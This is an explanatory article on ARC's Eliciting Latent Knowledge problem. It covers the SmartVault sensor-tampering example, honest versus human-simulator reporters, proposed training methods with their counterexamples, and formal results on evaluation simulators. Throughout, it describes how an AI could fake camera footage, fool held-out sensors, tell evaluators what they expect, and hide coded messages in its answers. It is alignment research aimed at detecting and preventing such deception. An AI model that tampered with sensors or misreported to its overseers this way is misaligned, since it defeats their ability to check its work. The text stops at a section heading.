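# Sensor Tampering in Eliciting Latent Knowledge: When the Camera Shows a Diamond That Is Gone

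## The SmartVault and the two ways a model can answer

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A model may work out facts about the world that never show up in its output, and the problem is how to train it to report them. Sensor tampering is the standard example. Suppose an AI picks its actions by how good the results will look on camera. An action can look good because it improves the results, or only because it interferes with the camera. A model that correctly predicts the doctored picture must in some sense have worked out that it was doctored, but its developers see only the picture.

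Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) described the problem, but did not solve it, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In much of the report, they propose training methods and describe a case in which each would fail. They use the same imaginary vault to test nearly all of these methods.

### The vault

The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond. It is full of sensors and actuators (devices a computer can move or switch). The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them.

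The core of this AI is a neural network called the predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next if the vault carries those actions out. Humans watch the predicted footage and rate it. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for them to follow, but they can see whether the footage ends with a diamond on the pedestal. Another model learns to imitate their ratings, so they don't have to watch every clip. The AI then searches through many action sequences, and the vault executes one whose predicted footage rates well.

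Nobody in this process ever rates the diamond itself. Here are three plans that the search might consider:

| Plan | What happens in the vault | Predicted footage | Human rating | True answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Trap the thief | The diamond stays where it is | Diamond on the pedestal | Good | Yes |
| B. Leave the door open | The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | Bad | No |
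| C. Put a picture of the diamond over the lens | The thief takes the diamond behind the picture | Diamond on the pedestal | Good | No |

The search compares plans only by their ratings. Plans A and C produce the same footage, so they get the same rating, and the search has no basis for choosing A over C. This can happen without the thief outwitting anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for general readers, stresses that the AI might be able to stop the thief easily and still get the same rating by helping to fake the picture.

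In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, Christiano observed that faking the picture stays about equally difficult while the real task gets harder. A strong enough search may therefore break the tie in favor of C, because C is easier to find. In an earlier essay, *My research methodology*, he had also noted that a fiction can look much better on camera than any future the AI could really bring about.

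More cameras or more careful raters might delay the problem. Christiano and colleagues wanted to address it directly by questioning the predictor. If the raters could ask whether the diamond is still there and get a truthful "no" for plan C, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

### What the predictor knows

All this assumes that the predictor has the information to answer. Under plan C, it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond. If it had missed the picture over the lens, it would have predicted an empty pedestal, so some part of its computation must have kept track of the picture. Here, "knows" means roughly that, and does not imply that the predictor is conscious or intends to hide anything.

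Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and do not expect one until someone solves the problem. Instead they restrict themselves to cases where there is little room for dispute. A counterexample to a training method has to meet three conditions:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how humans would answer more or less any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
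- Its answer is unambiguously wrong. The question has to be about something concrete, and the case has to be a central one. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original is a central case of theft. A thief who replaces its atoms one by one with new carbon, over many years, is not.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

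An appendix makes the condition on knowledge stricter by requiring that some feature of the model's computation track the fact reliably, and that this tracking be part of why the model predicts well. In plan C, once the picture covers the lens, the diamond's location may no longer affect the footage, and a predictor that learns only from footage could stop tracking the diamond. It would still have to track whether the picture is there, so "Is the camera showing what is in the room?" is a safer test question than "Where is the diamond?", unless the theft leaves some later trace on screen.

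The thief might use technology that no human understands. Cotra replied to this concern in the comments on *ARC's first technical report* that people need to understand the outcome but not how it came about. They know what it means for a diamond to be missing, however it went missing. Xu described the intended answer as the one a human would give if the sensors were working properly.

### The reporter

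Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as working in two stages. It first infers what is happening, then turns the result into video. To get answers from the predictor, its developers add a part called the reporter, which branches off after the first stage. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language.

Training the reporter requires correct answers, which nobody has for the complicated plans because those may fool the human raters. The baseline method therefore uses only questions that humans can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, using plans simple enough for people to follow from the footage and the list of actions. It occasionally tries to tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone notices. Humans label what happened in each clip, and gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's parameters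 to reduce its errors, trains the reporter until its answers match the labels. The developers then hope that it will keep answering truthfully when the plans get harder.

The hope is reasonable on its face, because the predictor already has an understanding of the scene, and putting it into words may be the most natural way to answer.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

Whether the hope holds depends on how the predictor works inside, and for a trained network nobody can say in much detail. Christiano and colleagues assume something simple. Their predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow marks that one variable depends on another. A node can be as broad as "Is the diamond in the room?" or as narrow as the voltage on one wire. The predictor fixes the nodes for the early footage and the actions, computes the joint probability of all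 the other nodes, and reads off the later footage. (This also settles the worry about plan C by assumption, if the diamond's location is one of the nodes.)

The human raters are also modeled as a Bayes net, with different nodes. They see the early footage, the actions and the later footage, and infer from these what probably happened.

There are two ways to build a reporter. The direct translator fills in each human node by applying some function to the predictor's nodes. For example, a human might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor instead has a node for every point in space, recording what is at that point. The translator searches these nodes for the diamond and sets the human node accordingly. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions from the predictor. It runs the human's inference on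 them and answers with whatever a human would conclude.

In symbols, let *x* stand for the early footage and the actions, and *w* for a possible state of the world according to the predictor. For the question whether the diamond is there:

- direct translator: the sum over all *w* of P(*w* | *x*) × D(*w*), where D(*w*) is 1 if the diamond is there in *w* and 0 if it is not;
- human simulator: the sum over all *w* of P(*w* | *x*) × H(*x*, *w*), where H(*x*, *w*) is the probability that a human would give after seeing the actions and the footage that *w* produces.

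In an example of plan C with invented numbers, the predictor gives 98% probability to worlds where the diamond is gone and 2% to worlds where it is still there, and the footage is the same in all of them. A human who watched the footage would be 99% sure the diamond was there. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers 2% and the human simulator answers 99%. Under plan B, where the footage shows an empty pedestal, both would answer close to zero.

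The baseline method trains only on cases like plan B and honest versions of plan A. Suppose humans label 1,000 clips of the weak AI at work, all correctly. The direct translator and the human simulator both match every label, so their training loss is identical and the data don't steer gradient descent toward either one.

Now suppose that 10 of the labels are wrong, because the raters misread something in the footage that the predictor had worked out correctly. The human simulator reproduces the raters' reasoning, mistakes included, and still matches all 1,000. The direct translator gives the true answer on those 10 clips and matches 990. The training loss counts its ten true answers as errors, which pushes the reporter towards the human simulator. (The mistakes do have to be predictable ones. If a rater's finger slipped ten times, neither reporter could foresee it and neither would gain.)

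Christiano and colleagues mostly leave labelling errors aside because they think there are promising ways to reduce them, and because the tie would remain even with perfect labels. Even with only a tie, training could produce the human simulator, which would answer "yes" for plan C. The raters would then approve the plan, and the search would have the same incentive to tamper as before.

The two reporters have stayed in use longer than most of the methods that ARC tested on them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on preparing models for stricter oversight than they face in training, still uses them to explain ELK. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's account of the group's current programme, treats the gap between making the world good and making the user think it is good as an open technical problem.

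### The builder and the breaker

The case against the baseline was one round of a game that ARC uses as its research method. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker responds with a test case that specifies how the predictor and the humans think. The builder says which reporter the method should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad one that it might produce instead. The builder can then ask for details and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new story. Otherwise, the builder needs a new method.

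An imagined failure can turn out to be impossible. In *My research methodology*, Christiano imagines an AI that predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom, then notices that this can't work when the computer running the simulation is part of the scene. But a version in which the AI's model is only more fine-grained than the human one, or simply alien, avoids this flaw and causes the same problem.

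The game can end with a method that nobody manages to break on paper, which is then ready for experiments. It can also end with a test case that defeats every method anyone can think of, which would be evidence that the problem has no solution of this kind. The standard is the worst case, so one coherent counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to reject a method. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on the method by an outside reader, points out that the breaker's claims establish only that the training signal cannot rule out the bad outcome, and that people mistake them for confident predictions.

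### Real networks are not Bayes nets

No trained network will be one tidy Bayes net. It will use shortcuts, different models for different situations, and procedures nobody has named. So why should a method's failure on a tidy Bayes net count against it?

Christiano and colleagues grant the premise. Their formal reply is that the test case is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, so a worst-case method has to handle it. That will not persuade anyone who doubts the worst-case standard. Their better reply is that an honest reporter is easy to describe in the Bayes-net case, as the direct translator shows. It would be odd for a method to succeed with real networks and fail here, where nothing seems to force the reporter to lie. They also expect real predictors to do something like Bayes-net inference in places. In *My research methodology*, Christiano adds that he had seen no alignment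 proposal that works *because* a model is complicated. A messy model is more likely to have some part that is easy to understand, but less likely to be easy to understand throughout.

Eliciting Latent Knowledge allows that the messiness of realistic networks could postpone the failure. As a caricature, a method that breaks down on a Bayes net with a billion parameters might work in a realistic network until it had a trillion. The test case is therefore good evidence that the baseline can fail, but poor evidence about when or how often it would.

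### Is the worst case too strict?

A method could fail ARC's standard and still work on every system anyone builds. Christiano and colleagues defend the standard mainly by arguing that a method that works for AI of about human ability might break down soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and too little time to find another. They also think the strict problem may be easier to work on, because thinking of one way a method could fail is faster than finding out how it behaves in practice, and toy cases are allowed.

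One commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* objected that researchers who keep assuming each speculative danger end up in a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space", having discarded simple methods that might have worked. The commenter argued that experiments could instead show under which training conditions a model comes to imitate its raters. The author replied that the builder is free to make that kind of argument, and that the game also works with probabilities, provided the builder states the assumptions that make a counterexample unlikely. This is a fair defence of the game, but it abandons the disputed rule that improbable counterexamples count in full.

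In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. By 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* listed most of the report's approaches as ones the group no longer pursued, although the group still wanted explanations of model behaviour that hold in the worst case. Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and in *returning to arc* he guessed that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He calls ARC's work a backup plan in case they do, and gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

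## More sensors and better labels

The baseline method cannot distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator because its labels come from people who see only the footage and the actions. An obvious fix is to give the labellers more evidence about the room or a better understanding of what the vault did.

Christiano and colleagues favor using many independent sensors but do not want to depend on them. The owner could end up installing more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Even a person who visits the vault and writes a report is a kind of sensor, and in the worst case the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

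Several readers of the report proposed cleverer ways to use extra evidence. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano responded with cases where these proposals could fail, but he did not estimate how likely those cases are.

### Held-out sensors

Suppose the vault has a microphone or an extra camera that the predictor never has to predict. The labellers see its readings before they answer, so they sometimes catch a trick that the main camera doesn't show. Training on their labels then penalizes a reporter that bases its answers only on the main camera.

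Christiano's counterexample is a human simulator that predicts the readings of every sensor and answers with what a human would conclude from them. This may take little extra computation, since the AI might notice the new sensors or infer their locations from the operators' past behaviour. If a plan fooled every sensor, the simulator would still answer that the diamond is safe.

John Maxwell, who had proposed held-out sensors, replied in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post with a way to remove the incentive to fool the new sensor. Let *A* be the actions, *S1* the readings of the original camera and *S2* those of the new sensor. The developers train a function F2(*A*, *S1*, *S2*) to predict where the diamond is, using scenes staged so that only a function that gives *S2* priority over the other inputs matches the labels. They then define F1(*A*, *S1*) = F2(*A*, *S1*, *s*), where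 *s* is a fixed recording in which nothing happens, and rate plans with F1. Because the *S2* input is the same for every plan, a plan can't get a higher rating by fooling the new sensor.

Maxwell's scheme assumes that the operators control what data the AI gets, because they have to stage the scenes that train F2 and choose the recording that F1 receives. (The same control would let them take another precaution Maxwell suggested, which is to train the AI only on data from before they installed the sensor, with no record of their past actions.) Maxwell thought the assumption fairly safe, but called the F2 scheme "a bit half-baked". The scheme's larger weakness is that F1 still rewards fooling the original camera. Where F2 relies on *S2*, every plan gets the same answer because the recording is fixed, and where it relies on *S1*, plan C (the picture over the lens) works as before. The real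 readings of *S2* would be useful only for checking the plan that the search picked.

John Wentworth's *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* uses held-out sensors to check for tampering, without a reporter. The predictor learns to predict all the sensors, but the search rates plans only by the predicted footage from the ordinary ones. If the predicted footage shows a diamond on the ordinary camera but an empty pedestal on the held-out one, the plan involves tampering. Fooling the held-out camera as well does not improve a plan's rating, so if it takes any extra effort, the search will favor a plan that doesn't do it.

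The system could still fool the second camera by accident. Commenters on the post pointed out that a screen placed far from both cameras deceives both, as does a fake diamond. They expected adding ordinary cameras to make this problem worse, because the easiest way to fool many cameras is a trick that works on any of them. A thief may also want to fool every sensor on purpose. The check becomes less reliable with repeated use, because if developers redesign the system after every alarm until the alarms stop, they may have selected a system whose tampering the alarm misses. Wentworth agreed with a commenter that the method is closer to a one-time test for failure than to a solution.

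### Sensors that nobody built

A more ambitious idea is to predict what imaginary sensors would show. Operators install real sensors in random places and train a model to predict a sensor's readings from its description. Labellers can then describe as many imaginary sensors as they like and look at the predicted readings.

But every sensor in the training data existed, so training does not discourage the model from treating descriptions of nonexistent sensors differently. If the model can distinguish sensors that exist from those that don't, a description of one that doesn't exist is evidence that somebody typed something strange into the dataset, and the model may predict whatever would follow from that.

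Maxwell suggested training the model on staged examples. In one, a robot arm disables a microphone, the crew swaps in a new one, and someone walks past. The developers splice the recordings together as if the first microphone had recovered, and train the model to predict the result. Christiano replied that the model might just learn to predict the output of the splicing process. He thought that asking what an ideal sensor would show runs into much the same trouble as asking what is really in the room.

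Correct predictions might not help either. Christiano imagines an army of tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with convincing copies. If someone broke an egg, the machines would make the sound of a cracking shell and produce a yolk. A less exotic AI might look for sensors and tamper with any it found. The correct answer to "What would another camera have shown?" may then be "a diamond", because the AI would have tampered with that camera too.

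### Experiments after the fact

The owner could also investigate after the vault has acted. A second AI might design an experiment to expose the trick, for example by explaining how to build an X-ray machine that reveals an empty room. This fails if the tampering has also corrupted the sensors that record the result or the actuators that carry out the experiment. An AI could tamper even with equipment that it relies on itself. It may have built other tools by then, or it may hide the real information in fine details of a harmless-looking video so that it can still use the camera.

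An AI that has to produce evidence of a problem could also propose an experiment that tampers with a working camera. If it can do this in any state of the vault, the owner learns nothing from the result. Counting steps might get around this. Exposing existing tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch, so the owner could treat a state as suspicious if a short sequence of actions makes the footage look wrong.

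Christiano's counterexample is an AI whose tampering is slow to undo. Suppose it takes *N* steps to undo 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering and reveal the problem. Then 200 steps of tampering take 10 steps to undo (*N* = 10), and 3,100 steps take 300 (*N* = 300).

| State of the vault | Steps spent on tampering | Steps needed to make the footage look wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | 200, by a simple attempt from scratch |
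| Lightly tampered | 200 | 10, by undoing the tampering |
| Heavily tampered | 3,100 | 300, by undoing the tampering |

The rule catches the light tampering, but the heavily tampered vault looks safer than the untouched one. Any *N* above 200 has this effect. The example assumes that nobody can make the heavily tampered vault look wrong more quickly, say by clumsily tampering with it a second time. If the owner selects plans by this rule, the search will favor plans that tamper more thoroughly.

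### Covert tampering that resembles visible tampering

To put a false picture on the camera, an AI has to specify the picture somewhere. With a slightly different specification, almost the same actions might produce an image of something physically impossible, and anyone could see that the image was fake. Labellers could therefore look for plans that closely resemble visible tampering, without understanding how the plans or the tampering work.

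Christiano's counterexample is a plan that fails if anyone changes it. The AI begins by installing a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions have a particular hash, a short code computed from the list of actions that almost certainly changes if any action does. Changing action 34,279 to alter the picture then produces no tampering, because the motors stop. A chaotic environment could have a similar effect without the device if a small change early in the plan made the later steps fail. Covert and visible tampering might be alike in some abstract way that the AI represents, yet look unrelated to a person comparing lists of actions.

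### An operator who knows the trick

In all these proposals, the labellers have to work out what the vault did. Christiano and colleagues also consider getting labels from someone who already knows. In their first such proposal, a trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the clips.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this clip wrong and the direct translator gets it right, so here, unlike in most cases, the training data favour honest reporting.

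A more careful human simulator removes the direct translator's advantage. It still uses human concepts, but it applies them as thoroughly as it can and checks all one hundred weaknesses. It then finds number 9 whenever the predictor has found it. If the predictor has missed it, the direct translator gets the clip wrong as well, so no clip in the training set now distinguishes the two reporters.

The direct translator, unlike the careful simulator, reports the tampering when the vault's AI uses something that no human knows, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. A human operator could have found such an attack only by extraordinary luck, and would have been as surprised by it as the observers.

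### AI help, and what it costs

If people lack the concepts to recognize an attack, AI systems might be able to teach them. Most proposals for training assistants to do this safely break hard questions into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such methods work and that the assistants honestly explain whatever they discover. The operator can then use this new knowledge to plan attacks, and a reporter that reasons with the old human concepts will mislabel those attacks.

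The counterexample is that the assistants may need more resources to find the predictor's knowledge than gradient descent did. Gradient descent found that knowledge because it helped to predict footage, but the assistants have to find it through a faster version of ordinary science, in steps that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare training a stronger version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does, which could take far more resources.

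ARC requires that a solution take only slightly more computation than training the ordinary AI. Otherwise developers would have an economic reason to build the cheaper, unsafe version. Within that limit, the assistants may not discover everything the predictor has learned, and a human simulator that uses the best explanations they could produce would again match every label. Nobody has shown that science must take more computation than gradient descent, but someone defending this method in ARC's game would have to show that it never does.

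### Imitative generalization

If gradient descent learns more cheaply than science, perhaps people could borrow its results. Imitative generalization is a speculative proposal for searching directly for the change to human beliefs that would make people predict best. Trying out every change on real people would take too long, so a trained model predicts how a person with AI assistants would reason after adopting it. The search looks for the change *z* with the highest value of

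log P(*z*) + the sum over all clips of log P(later footage | early footage, actions, *z*).

The first term measures how plausible people initially find the change. The second measures how well they would predict the footage after adopting it. A human operator then uses the improved model of the world to run the vault and label the clips. If all goes well, the labels reflect the best model that can be found with the available resources, including parts that scientists would have taken too long to discover.

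The hope is that *z* adds to what people know, for instance about transistors, without changing their concepts of diamonds and robbers. But the model that predicts best may not contain either concept. It could also keep the words but change their meanings, which is worse if nobody notices. The operator would then predict the footage very well but have no way to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

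### Ontology mismatch

An ontology, in this sense, is the set of things a model reasons about. A mismatch means that the predictor's variables do not match human concepts. A simple example is a predictor that tracks atoms while people think about solid objects. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the real problem will be so simple, and worry more about computations that people would not recognize as concepts of any kind.

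Having access to the model itself should still help. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) compares this to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it, along with the program that turns the code into video. Working out that code through science might take tens of thousands of years, but finding ourselves in it might take only a few, and the right match might be obvious once someone had found it. The goal, though, is a procedure for recognizing the right match in any model, and the report doesn't have one. Labeling some clips and searching for a translation that fits them is the baseline method again, which can produce a human simulator. The report leaves open whether this problem made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK at the time.

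Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offer some grounds for optimism in *Natural Latents*. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have largely picked out what the words could refer to. They also cite evidence that neural networks contain recognizable human concepts and that different networks tend to converge on similar representations.

Their theorem gives a condition that guarantees translation is possible. It concerns two agents, here a human and a predictor, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with a hidden variable Λ (lambda), chosen so that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ. The human's Λ is guaranteed to be a function of the predictor's exactly when *X*₁ alone and *X*₂ alone each determine the human's Λ. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium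 meets this condition. Any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, one chunk carries no further information about another. The condition is necessary because the predictor might use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as its hidden variable, so the human's Λ must be a function of each.

In the vault, let *X*₁ be the footage and *X*₂ the reading of a scale under the pedestal. In ordinary clips, either one reveals whether the diamond is there. When a picture covers the lens, the footage no longer does, so the condition fails in the case that matters. Wentworth and Lorell prove an approximate version that allows occasional failures, but it limits uncertainty only on average, so it guarantees little about rare clips. Even if a translation is guaranteed to exist, training may not find it.

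### What correct feedback can guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether rewarding correct answers is enough to produce an honest agent when there is no ontology mismatch. They assume that the agent and the true environment share the same set of variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them.

They describe the environment, *M*∗, as a Bayes net with added nodes for the agent's decisions and its reward. The agent has its own model of the environment, *M*ᴬ. It sees certain variables, Pa(*D*), without error, and gives an answer *D* to a question about a variable *Y* that the developers cannot observe. An honest answer is the value *y* that maximizes Pr(*Y* = *y* | Pa(*D*)) according to *M*ᴬ. An evaluator gives a verdict *E*, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise. An agent that always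 gives the answer it expects from the evaluator is an evaluation simulator, which generalizes the human simulator to any evaluator.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators that make learnable mistakes. Let *S* be the set of conditions under which training takes place. A mistake is learnable if, somewhere in *S*,

argmax over *y* of Pr(*E* = *y* | Pa(*D*)) ≠ argmax over *y* of Pr(*Y* = *y* | Pa(*D*)).

Every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator when its best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose an agent has to say whether a piece of code works. It assigns a 70% chance to the code being broken and an 80% chance to the evaluator passing it. Answering "it works" earns 0.8 on average, while the honest answer, "it's broken", earns 0.2.

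An agent is "robustly capable" if its behaviour earns the highest possible expected reward under every condition considered, which is a lot to require of a trained network. The theorem also covers only environments with a single decision and a single reward, where the best behaviour depends on the conditions and the answer affects the reward only directly, and it holds for almost all of those environments. Within those limits, it proves in general what the ten mislabelled clips showed in the baseline case.

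*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to make the simulation of evaluators useful. During training, each prompt describes how the evaluator errs. When the model is later used, the prompt describes an evaluator that makes no errors. In one experiment, a model judged users' answers to one-digit sums and earned a reward for agreeing even when the user was wrong. The prompt stated how strongly the evaluator favoured agreement. When the prompt then described an evaluator with no such bias, the rate of false agreement averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without descriptions. The habit persisted in three of the nine training runs. The method also requires developers to describe what is wrong with their labels, and in the vault example they may not know that anything is wrong.

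Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. Let *I* contain every possible set of conditions, and let *S* ⊊ *I* contain those used in training. Suppose the evaluator never errs in *S* but errs under some σ outside it. If a training strategy *T* is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on *S*, then *T* may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

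The proof compares two goals. *U* rewards the most probable value of *Y* given what the agent sees, and *Ũ* rewards agreement with *E*. The evaluator is right throughout *S*, so the same behaviour is optimal for both goals there, but they require different answers under σ. An agent that pursues *Ũ* everywhere therefore behaves optimally in training and dishonestly under σ, and an indifferent strategy provides no basis for rejecting it.

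The paper's title is stronger than this result. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. If a training strategy is indifferent between an honest agent and a dishonest one, it follows almost immediately that training may produce the dishonest one. The theorem does not give a probability for that outcome, which could occur in one run in a million or in nearly all of them. Real training favours some networks over others that fit the data equally well, and the theorem does not settle whether it tends to favour honest ones.

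It also does not rule out methods that look inside the model. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work use feedback from interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. A method that scores how a reporter arrives at its answers could score two reporters differently even if they give the same answers.

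## Selecting an honest reporter by how it works inside

The usual way to build such a score into training is a regularizer, a penalty that depends on how the reporter works and not just on its answers. Christiano and colleagues would have gradient descent minimize

question-answering loss + penalty.

With error-free labels, the direct translator and the human simulator score equally on the first term, so training favors whichever has the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues tried five penalties.

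### Size and effort

A penalty on complexity might favor a direct translator over a human simulator. The translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, which seems simpler than containing a whole model of how people reason about the vault and a procedure for drawing inferences from it. The penalty is more likely to favor the translator if each reporter answers just one kind of question. A translator that only reports where the diamond is needs just a few definitions, while a simulator still needs the entire human model.

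But the translator's definitions get longer as the predictor grows, while the human model stays the same size. In an example with invented numbers, the human model takes 50 million bits to write down, the full set of questions involves 1,000 concepts, and the diamond question involves 10.

| Predictor | Bits to define one concept | Translator, all questions | Translator, diamond question only | Human simulator, either job |
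|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,000 | 10 million | 100,000 | 50 million |
| Large | 200,000 | 200 million | 2 million | 50 million |
| Very large | 10 million | 10 billion | 100 million | 50 million |

The penalty selects the translator for both jobs when the predictor is small, and the simulator for both when it is very large. Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that has to count the people in a room using a predictor's model of physics, which describes the world first as rigid bodies, then as molecules, then atoms, then fields. They admit that the example isn't realistic and can't go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. But existing networks already look complicated enough inside that translating them could take a lot of bits.

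A penalty on computation time seems to fail in the same way. A simulator has to run inference in the human model to answer even one question, while a translator only has to look up the answer, but in a predictor with 10¹³ nodes the lookup could also take a long time. This penalty is more promising, though, because inference doesn't take a fixed amount of time. A simulator that does the best inference it can could take longer and longer on a hard case, while the translator can reuse the inference the predictor has already done.

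That helps only if the training clips take people a lot of effort to understand but the predictor can still understand them. If people can work out every clip easily, the simulator again needs only a fixed amount of computation, and with a big enough predictor it needs less than the translator. An encrypted message is hard for people, but the predictor can't read it either, so it gives the translator no advantage. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever dataset would solve this.

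### The robber who fixes the camera first

The penalty can also depend on which of the predictor's variables the reporter reads. A human simulator needs the predicted footage, which is "downstream" of everything else in the predictor's computation. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and long afterwards the screen rips. A direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, while a simulator also needs the later computation of whether the camera will show anything wrong.

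Christiano and colleagues would therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation that goes into the variables it reads, plus its own. If its own computation weren't counted, a reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's work itself.

Under this penalty, a reporter does better if it reads the variables gradually and stops as soon as it is certain of an answer. An honest reporter stops when it can establish that the diamond stays, while a dishonest one also stops when it can establish that a human will believe the diamond stays. Human beliefs are correct throughout the training set, so this extra stopping condition never reduces accuracy there, and it may sometimes save time.

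Suppose a competent robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, leaves no clue that a person could find, and goes through with the theft only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has worked out that the camera is useless, it may still have to work out whether the robber steals anything, but the humans will believe the diamond is safe either way. The dishonest reporter can therefore say the diamond is safe without reading any more of the predictor's computation, while the honest reporter has to keep reading and uses more compute.

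### Other predictors and other inputs

A translator is like a dictionary for a single language. To decide whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, and in a different predictor those nodes would stand for something else. A human simulator only has to find the footage, so it works with any predictor that stores footage in the same way. This suggests a penalty of

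log(number of predictors with which the reporter works well),

where "works well" means roughly that people find its answers plausible, given the predictions.

A human simulator can get around this by checking which predictor it has been given and answering with gibberish unless that predictor is the right one. It then works with exactly one predictor, and log 1 is zero. The check requires a description of the right predictor, which adds to the reporter's complexity, but even an enormous predictor can have a short description. For example, a physics simulation may track a huge number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

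The last of the five penalties compares answers across inputs. If two clips have nearly identical actions and footage but tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that clip reveals that it is dishonest. To avoid this, a dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across exponentially many possible comparisons, which might be more work than telling the truth.

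Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. It is less clear whether cheating takes little effort. They argue that the checks depend mostly on the human model, so the effort needed to pass them may not grow with the size of the predictor. If it doesn't, cheating again takes less effort than translating once the predictor is large enough. They call this argument far from watertight, and it is the weakest of their five counterexamples.

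They were still fairly hopeful after these failures. At first they had thought the hard part was finding any loss function that favors the translator, and several of the penalties do favor it in the simplest cases. They expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022 toward either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano was more cautious, giving a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

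### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had listed. ARC then described how each family of winning proposals could still fail. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

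One natural proposal, which won only an honorable mention, was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the footage is the same, since the human simulator's answers would not. A reporter can earn this reward without being honest by using the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the stories that a human would find compatible with the footage.

#### A reporter that is useful to a second AI

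Random answers are useless, so many entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for useful ones. A second AI sees the reporter's answers and uses them for a task, most often guessing the predictor's internal activations. The better it does, the higher the reporter's reward. If the second AI has limited computing power, honest descriptions of the world might help it most.

But answers can carry information in a code unrelated to their meaning. A reporter could encode it in its choice of wording, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle from the footage, such as whether each of 20 wires behind the wall is cut. Suppose that for each wire, independently, the true answer is "no" 99% of the time. Twenty honest answers then carry about 1.6 bits of information. If the reporter and the second AI instead treat "yes" and "no" as arbitrary symbols, 20 answers can carry 20 bits.

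Entrants patched this by stripping out variations in wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The reporter then has to hide its message in its choice of a complete, coherent story. Alignment Research Center considered it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could do this efficiently, and awarded prizes to the proposals that forced the center to make that assumption. However, the footage leaves some facts open, and the reporter could still hide its message in answers about those that have little connection to the rest of the story. Questions about the far side of the moon are easy to leave out. But the footage also leaves open whether someone has tampered with the camera, and a message hidden in that answer would overwrite the information the owner wants.

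Making the reporter useful to a person doesn't work either. A human simulator has already seen the predicted footage, and it describes a world in which a human would expect that footage. People who rely on its description therefore predict the footage better than they would if they were told the truth.

#### A continuous reporter

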